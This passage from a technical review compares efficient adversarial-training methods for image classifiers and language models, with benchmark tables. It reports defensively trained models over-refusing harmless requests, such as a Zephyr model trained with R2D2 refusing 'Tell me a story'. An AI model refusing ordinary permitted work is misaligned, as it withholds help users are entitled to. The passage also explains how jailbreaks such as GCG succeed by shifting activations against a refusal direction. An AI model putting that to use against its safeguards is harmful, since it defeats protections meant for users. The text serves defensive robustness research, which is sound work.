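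The reduction in memory is clearer. Peak memory fell from 25.4 to 11.0 gigabytes on Pythia and from 56.4 to 14.8 on Qwen, because the optimiser no longer stores data for billions of weights. Measured time per step fell by 32% on Pythia and 13% on Qwen. A developer whose graphics card doesn't have enough memory for full LAT may have good reason to accept the loss of robustness.

The tests probably overstate the robustness of every model in the table. GCG ran for ten rounds with 128 candidates each, about 1/200 of the usual search of 500 rounds with 512 each. No attack used knowledge of which layer and tokens the edit protects. On a task with very short prompts, where the suffix is almost as long as the prompt, GCG still succeeded 52% of the time against the method and 88% against LAT, compared with 4% against R2D2.

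All these models are classifiers. The computational savings should carry over to chat models, since the savings don't depend on the classification layer. The robustness may not carry over, because a chat model produces a long answer and an attacker can rewrite the whole request.

### Replacing the search with a known direction

For chat models, a developer may be able to do without the gradient search altogether. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, build on earlier evidence that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. They find it by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. If r̂ is that direction scaled to length 1, their method, ReFAT, replaces each harmful request's activation h with

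h − r̂(r̂ᵀh) + r̂m

where m is the average component along r̂ for harmless requests. The request then looks harmless along this direction, and the model has to learn to refuse it anyway. Computing the direction takes only forward passes on a sample of requests, and applying it takes almost no computation.

This is a useful attack only if real jailbreaks do something similar. Yu and colleagues measured how GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks shift the activations, and found that all four shifts pointed largely against the refusal direction. When they reset the component along r̂ to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. This is stronger evidence than the similarity alone because it shows that the attacks depend on the shift.

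*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ReFAT with targeted LAT under the same training setup. It also tested its own method, which learns many perturbations at once without a target answer. The scores are the average harmfulness of the answers, so lower is better. TAP rewrites the request repeatedly, and CodeChameleon is a code-based attack.

| Model | Training | GCG | TAP | CodeChameleon |
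|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 29.8 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| | Targeted LAT | 4.5 | 7.8 | 19.2 |
| | ReFAT | 5.7 | 9.1 | 18.7 |
| | Target-free | 2.2 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| Mistral 7B | none | 63.3 | 65.5 | 25.9 |
| | Targeted LAT | 9.7 | 19.3 | 22.8 |
| | ReFAT | 8.9 | 17.6 | 22.3 |
| | Target-free | 3.2 | 11.2 | 8.9 |

ReFAT did about as well as targeted LAT on both models, and slightly better on Qwen2.5 7B, without any PGD steps. Computing the attack can therefore add almost no extra compute to this kind of training. Neither method helped much against CodeChameleon, perhaps because both train against one kind of harmful behaviour at a time.

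The target-free method adds vectors v₁, …, v_K at an early layer and measures the average shift cₖ that each one causes at a later layer. It chooses the vectors to maximise the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix [c₁, …, c_K]. This favours shifts that are large and point in different directions. For example, two shifts of length 1 give a norm of 1.41 if they are parallel and 2 if they are perpendicular. Some of the learned vectors made the model answer in other languages, play a role or write code, which may explain the better results on CodeChameleon.

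The variety of the vectors seems to matter more than their number. In an experiment on Qwen, the 64 most dissimilar vectors worked as well as all 512. Chen and colleagues don't compare training times, but ReFAT probably takes less computation because their method still needs a gradient search. All these methods also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

### Low-rank adapters for vision transformers

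Chen and colleagues trained every model in their comparison with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common way to fine-tune few parameters. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices of rank r:

W + BA

For a 768-by-768 weight matrix W and rank r = 32, LoRA's correction has 8% as many parameters as W. LoRA usually changes the matrices in every layer, whereas ReFT edits the hidden states at one layer.

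LoRA shouldn't save much time in adversarial training. It skips only the weight gradients, which take about a third of a training pass, and attack passes can skip those even in full fine-tuning. With PGD-10, full fine-tuning takes the equivalent of 10 × 2/3 + 1 ≈ 7.7 training passes per update, and LoRA takes 11 × 2/3 ≈ 7.3, a saving of about 4% before counting the extra computation for the adapters.

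Measurements on vision transformers disagree even about whether LoRA is faster. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FullLoRA*, found that it cut training time by more than a quarter. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, found that each step took 46% longer than with full fine-tuning. Both papers trained ViT-Base, starting from ordinary pre-trained weights:

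| Method | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (Yuan) | Hours (Yuan) | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (Wang) | Seconds per step (Wang) | Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack (Yuan) | Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack (Wang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 48.3% | 11.2 | 41.2% | 1.12 | 22.1% | 14.9% |
| LoRA | 45.1% | 8.1 | 38.6% | 1.63 | 18.4% | 4.9% |
| FullLoRA | 47.0% | 8.4 | 39.1% | – | 20.8% | 5.7% |
| SAFT | – | – | 41.6% | 1.11 | – | 14.3% |

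The difference in time may be because Yuan and colleagues' code for full fine-tuning also computed weight gradients during the attack, which doesn't use them. Full fine-tuning would then take 11 passes instead of 7.7, and LoRA would save about a third. If the code skips those gradients, the small extra multiplications in the adapters could easily make LoRA slower than full fine-tuning.

FullLoRA improves on LoRA by normalising the input to each adapter. Yuan and colleagues had found that the scale and offset of the normalisation layers differed especially between ordinary and adversarially trained models. FullLoRA also adds adapters to the patch embedding and the classification head. On ImageNet, it reached 45.2% accuracy under AutoAttack after 153 hours of training, compared with 47.4% after 207 hours for full fine-tuning and 42.3% after 151 hours for LoRA.

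LoRA's near-total failure on Tiny ImageNet in the newer paper may be due to the training settings. Yuan and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 for LoRA and 0.1 for full fine-tuning, while Wang and colleagues list a single rate of 0.04. They also used smaller images. The CIFAR-10 result is more reliable, since LoRA loses around three points of robustness in both papers.

The paper's own method, SAFT, trains a sparse selection of the original weights instead of adding adapters. It spends one epoch measuring the average size of each weight's gradient on adversarial examples, then trains only the 5% of weights in the attention and MLP matrices with the largest gradients. SAFT matched full fine-tuning's robustness on CIFAR-10 but lost 2.5 points of clean accuracy. As with the surrogate, robustness depends heavily on the selection rule. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 44.4% when the weights were chosen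 by adversarial gradients, 25.4% when they were chosen by gradients on clean images, and 11.9% when they were chosen at random. SAFT reduced peak memory by 15% but saved no time, because the chosen weights are scattered and the backward pass still computes every gradient.

Researchers have also combined LoRA with adversarial training for models that process both images and text. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that this combination made CLIP, which matches images with captions, more robust to FGSM and PGD using only a few training examples. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) starts with weak attacks and gradually strengthens them. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) puts adapters only in the projection head, which produces the encoder's final output, but computing an attack on the input still requires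 backpropagating through the whole frozen encoder.

Because LoRA barely changes the attack computation, a developer can combine it with methods that reduce the compute needed for each pass. Yuan and colleagues added AGAT, which drops the image patches that receive the least attention. On CIFAR-10, FullLoRA with AGAT took 3.9 hours, about a third as long as full fine-tuning, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.3% to 41.0%. Most of that loss came from AGAT, which scored 42.9% with full fine-tuning. In the original ImageNet experiments, AGAT had reduced robustness very little.

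## What the savings cost and how to compare them

Papers on these methods report savings from about 30% to a factor of 299, but a bigger number doesn't mean a better method. Each paper chose its own unit and its own baseline:

| Method | Reported saving | Unit | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free training | 7 times faster | minutes | PGD-7 |
| ATTA-1 | 15 times faster | minutes | PGD-10, probably on a longer schedule |
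| AGAT on ViT-Base | 35% less | hours | Fast AT |
| EarlyRobust on IMDB | 12.6 times faster | training time | PGD on the full BERT |
| Robust Bird | 73% less | arithmetic operations | PGD-10 on the full network |
| CAPO | 299 times less | forward and backward passes | R2D2 |
| ReFT with a surrogate | 30% less | operations per update | LAT |

The reported savings are not directly comparable. AGAT's 35% saving is measured against Fast AT, which already takes two passes per update instead of PGD-10's eleven, so AGAT would be roughly eight times faster than PGD-10. ATTA's speedup falls from a factor of 15 to about five when ATTA and its baseline follow the same schedule. Pruning accounts for a factor of only 1.7 in EarlyRobust's 12.6.

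Estimates of how many times more training time or computation R2D2 takes than CAT range from 4 to 490. The figure of 490 compares the times per batch that Xhonneux et al. measured, although the R2D2 batch was four times larger. He et al. trained text classifiers with both methods and counted operations per 512-token training example. By this count, R2D2 took 20 times as much computation as CAT for Llama 3.1 8B, 5 times for Pythia-1.4B and 4.4 times for Qwen2.5 3B. These ratios are lower partly because He et al. spread the computation for R2D2's suffix search over all the training examples, while the highest ratios count only the updates that include a search.

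The size of a saving depends on the unit used, even within one experiment. On Qwen, He and colleagues' surrogate method used 41% fewer operations than LAT but took only 13% less time. They attribute the difference to fixed overheads, such as starting and synchronising work on the graphics card. The number of trainable parameters is an even worse guide to time and memory savings. CAT trained under 1% of Qwen's parameters, yet each update took 33% longer than LAT's and used 91% as much memory.

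Most reported speed-ups also exclude the compute used for tuning. If a developer has to try five settings on each new dataset, a method five times faster than PGD saves no time over a single PGD run, which is why Teymourian and colleagues kept one set of hyperparameters for SORA throughout. Xhonneux and colleagues report at least 1,904 GPU-hours for all their experiments, while a single CAT run on Zephyr takes about 13. The total covers several models and many comparison runs, not just tuning, but a developer who adapts CAT to a new model will probably need more than one run.

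### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao built the FastAT Benchmark to remove these differences from comparisons of fast training methods on images. They rewrote over twenty methods in one codebase and gave them all the same optimiser, data augmentation, batch size and 100-epoch schedule. With each method, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and the closely related PreActResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, but they tested no transformers. They allowed no extra or synthetic images, ran each method with three random seeds, and recorded training time and peak memory as well as accuracy.

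The table includes four single-step methods not mentioned earlier. NuAT and GAT penalise differences between a network's outputs on clean and altered images, LIET removes label information during training, and SSAT builds on an analysis of catastrophic overfitting. FGSM-PGI refers to prior-guided initialization.

| Method | CIFAR-10, PGD-50 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet, hours |
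|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.3% | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 7.9 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 54.2% | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 7.9 |
| NuAT | 54.6% | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 4.3 |
| LIET | 56.0% | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 3.2 |
| FGSM-PGI | 55.8% | 49.9% | 26.3% | 19.6% | 3.1 |
| GAT | 53.8% | 49.2% | 22.1% | 11.3% | 4.0 |
| GradAlign | 52.9% | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 10.0 |
| N-FGSM | 53.1% | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 2.3 |
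| SSAT | 51.5% | 38.3% | 18.8% | 11.9% | 2.6 |

NuAT was the most robust single-step method on CIFAR-10 but the least robust of all methods on the other two datasets. Pan and Yao describe the rankings as broadly stable across datasets, which is true of LIET, FGSM-PGI and N-FGSM but not of NuAT or GAT. A researcher who compared the methods only on CIFAR-10, as is common in this field, would have chosen the wrong one.

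The ranking of methods also depends on the attack used to test them. Under PGD-50, SSAT beat plain PGD training by five points, but under AutoAttack it was six points behind. GradAlign's rank depends on whether training time counts, since on Tiny ImageNet it took longer than the PGD training it was meant to replace. Memory use can also rule out a method. On Tiny ImageNet, FGSM-PGI used 18.6 gigabytes and N-FGSM used 4.6.

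Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but whether they surpass it depends on the baseline. They describe weight averaging as part of the common settings, yet they list PGD with and without it separately, and the two results differ by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10. PGD with weight averaging is therefore the fairer baseline. LIET came within half a point of it on all three datasets and took 33% to 40% as long. That saving is real but much smaller than the factors in the first table.

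The benchmark also partly hides catastrophic overfitting. Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images, which amounts to early stopping. Even plain FGSM training scored 37.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, although its accuracy under attack is often zero by the end of training. A developer who copies a method from the table also has to select checkpoints this way.

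LIET and another of the tested methods come from Pan and Yao's own group, so it helps that they have released the code and settings.

### A cheap defence that only looked strong

Adversarial training can raise a model's score under PGD by removing adversarial examples or by making the gradients useless for finding them. The second outcome, called gradient masking or obfuscated gradients, is a particular danger in single-step training because the network can lower its training loss by defeating one weak attack.

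Croce and Hein show how this can happen with the usual cross-entropy loss. Let z be the network's score for each class, p the probabilities it computes from them and y the correct class. The gradient that PGD follows is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓz_i

If the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so both terms are close to 0. In computer arithmetic they can round to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. On one published CIFAR-10 network, even an improved version of PGD with this loss only reduced accuracy from 81.3% on clean images to 79.7%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 40.2%.

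One of AutoAttack's remedies is a loss that doesn't depend on the network's confidence:

−( z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the top scores are 10, 7 and 4 and the first belongs to the correct class, the loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 makes the network far more confident, but the loss is still −0.5 and the attack still has a gradient to follow.

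The method in *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) is the clearest case of a low-compute defence that failed a better test. It takes one attack step from a random start, towards the wrong class with the highest predicted probability. It also moves some of the label's probability from the correct class to the others. If the others share it equally, the correct class keeps 50% in the main CIFAR-10 setting and each of the other nine gets about 5.6%.

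Their best network scored 66.9% under PGD-20, compared with 47.6% for their own PGD-trained network. Their testing was thorough for the time. The network still scored 59.3% after 1,000 attack steps with a different loss, and attacks transferred from other networks were weaker than direct ones, which they took as evidence against gradient masking.

Croce and Hein measured the network's accuracy under AutoAttack at 26.9%. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.0% in the same test, so the first network's 19-point lead became a 17-point deficit. Cross-entropy PGD, even with automatic step sizes, reduced the first network's accuracy only to 69.6%. The attacks that broke it targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn.

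In hindsight, Wang and Zhang's design was itself a reason for doubt. They aimed for small gradients because gradient-based attacks would then be likely to fail, however many steps they took. Small gradients make adversarial examples harder to find but don't necessarily remove them. Their tests with transferred attacks weren't a strong check either, because the attacks came from an undefended network or from another network trained the same way.

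Altered labels may inflate PGD scores more generally. In Wang and Zhang's experiments, label smoothing, which spreads part of the label's probability evenly over the wrong classes, raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 43.4% to 53.3%. Pan and Yao use label smoothing for every method in their benchmark, which is another reason to rely on its AutoAttack columns.

Most fast methods lost much less under the stronger test. Croce and Hein's evaluation lowered YOPO's score from 48.0% to 44.8%, Fast AT's from 46.1% to 43.2% and Free training's from 46.2% to 41.5%. The drops for YOPO and Fast AT are close to the three points that PGD training lost. Free training lost 4.7 points, which moved it from level with Fast AT to 1.7 points behind.

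A good robustness test can take more computation than fast training. An image that survives AutoAttack needs roughly 1,900 gradient computations and 5,000 additional forward passes. Testing a network with 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images takes at least 8.5 million gradient computations, while 15 epochs of Fast AT take 1.5 million. Researchers who try many fast methods are therefore tempted to save computation on the test.

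### Small test sets and familiar attacks

This problem is worse for chat models. Xhonneux and colleagues tested with only the first 40 HarmBench requests because attacks such as GCG take so long. At 20 minutes per attack on a 7-billion-parameter model, 40 GCG attacks take about 13 hours on one A100, as long as training Zephyr with CAT.

A test on 40 requests can detect a large improvement but is too small to rank good defences. Distinguishing a true attack success rate of 10% from one of 20% with reasonable reliability takes about 200 requests per model, or 67 hours of GCG. By comparison, the sampling error for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images is about one percentage point.

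Larger samples don't help if the attack is too similar to the one in training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained spam classifiers of many sizes on GCG suffixes, then placed the adversarial string elsewhere in the email. When they inserted it 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness and some of the smaller ones stopped improving. When they put it at the start, no model was reliably robust, so an attacker who knew about the training would only have to move the string.

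The length of the attack also matters. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's computation, both with and without adversarial training. A single success rate therefore applies to only one amount of computation, and a short attack makes every defence look more robust than a longer one would.

### Clean accuracy and refusals

Robustness usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a ranking by robust accuracy alone can favour a method that few developers would want. Pan and Yao's results for CIFAR-100 show the choice:

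| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| SSAT | 66.8% | 18.8% |
| FGSM-PGI | 56.6% | 26.3% |
| LIET | 50.5% | 26.6% |

LIET is the most robust, but only by 0.3 points, and its clean accuracy is six points lower than FGSM-PGI's. If an attacker alters a share q of the inputs, overall accuracy is (1 − q) × clean + q × robust. FGSM-PGI has higher overall accuracy than LIET unless q is above about 95%, and SSAT has higher overall accuracy than both if q is below about 58%. This average is the wrong measure where a single successful attack does serious harm. Robust accuracy matters most there, and none of the three methods is robust enough.

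The equivalent problem in chat models is over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. Standard benchmarks can miss it because of the chat template, the markers placed around each message to separate the user's words from the model's. Safety tests normally use the template, but knowledge tests such as MMLU and ARC normally don't, so they measure the model in a different mode from the one users meet. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic, since a deployed model can't switch off its template when a request is harmless.

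Another weakness of ARC is that it compares only the probabilities of the answer options. Suppose a model gives a 98% probability to starting a refusal, 1% to the correct option and less than 1% to each of the others. ARC counts the question as correct, although a user would almost always get a refusal.

R2D2 had this flaw. The Zephyr model trained with it kept reasonable benchmark scores, but in conversation it refused to respond to "Tell me a story", though it answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The model had partly learned to refuse commands, which is how most harmful requests in its training data were phrased. This also explains its fair score on MT-Bench, which uses the template but phrases its requests differently.

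Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the style of HarmBench's commands and counted refusals by hand, with the template on. CAT refused far fewer of them than R2D2, and on Phi-3-mini CAPO refused fewer than CAT. Both CAT and CAPO still trade usefulness for robustness, and the balance depends on the chosen settings, so two defences are comparable only at similar usefulness. On Zephyr, for instance, WARDEN had lower attack success but refused more than half of the harmless requests.

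### Where to spend the saved compute

A developer who trains more efficiently can keep the savings or use them for a larger model, more data or more adversarial training. For language classifiers, more adversarial training looks like the best use. Howe and colleagues studied models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and found that increasing size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, the success rate of the GCG attack fell from almost 100% on the smallest model to under 20% on the largest. On spam, it was higher for a model with 6.7 billion parameters than for one with 124 million.

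Adversarial training reduced attack success at every model size. Five rounds of 1,000 training examples each cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. For one attack strength on the spam task, adversarial training with only 0.001% of the pretraining compute cut the rate from 50% to under 10%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but they used more compute in total because each round took much more. With a fixed compute budget, a smaller model given more adversarial training is therefore more robust, at least against the attack used in training. Larger models' robustness carried over better when the attack changed.

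The quality of the training attack also affects how much robustness a model gains. When Howe and colleagues trained on random suffixes, which take little computation to produce, GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, but larger models gained less.

Howe and colleagues also compared the defender's compute with the attacker's. At every model size, doubling the compute for adversarial training meant that an attacker needed more compute, but less than twice as much, to keep a 2% success rate. For example, if the attacker's compute grows with the square root of the defender's, four times as much training only doubles the compute needed for an attack. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and the researchers suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if this trend continues.

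They trained on GCG attacks and note that latent-space methods could change their results. Under the same square-root assumption, a hundredfold saving in training would let the defender raise the attacker's costs tenfold for the same money. That holds only if the cheaper training gives the same robustness, which is doubtful for training on embedding attacks when attackers rewrite their prompts.

For images, the best results come from increasing model size and data together. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They fitted the loss with

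L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are fitted constants, and the quality of the synthetic images changes B and E. In a separate fit for high-quality images, the best model size grew with compute to the power 0.56 and the best dataset size to the power 0.43. A developer with three times the compute should thus use a model about 1.8 times larger and 1.6 times as many images. With poor images the powers were 0.73 and 0.27, so extra data was worth less.

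This balance matched the previous best robustness with 20% less training compute. A larger run reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record. But Bartoldson and colleagues used ten-step PGD throughout, so their law may not hold for single-step training. Pan and Yao also caution that huge synthetic datasets may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate the scores.

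The fitted scaling curves level off near 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many as their best run. In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on images that AutoAttack had altered, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer looked like their original class. Some of the models' remaining errors are therefore due to invalid test images.

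Vision transformers also need data to benefit from size, as the AdvXL experiments showed. Howe and colleagues' results are a less certain guide for chat models, because they adversarially trained only classifiers. The experiments with paraphrased and generated prompts suggest that developers should use any spare compute for a wider variety of harmful requests before adding more attack steps.
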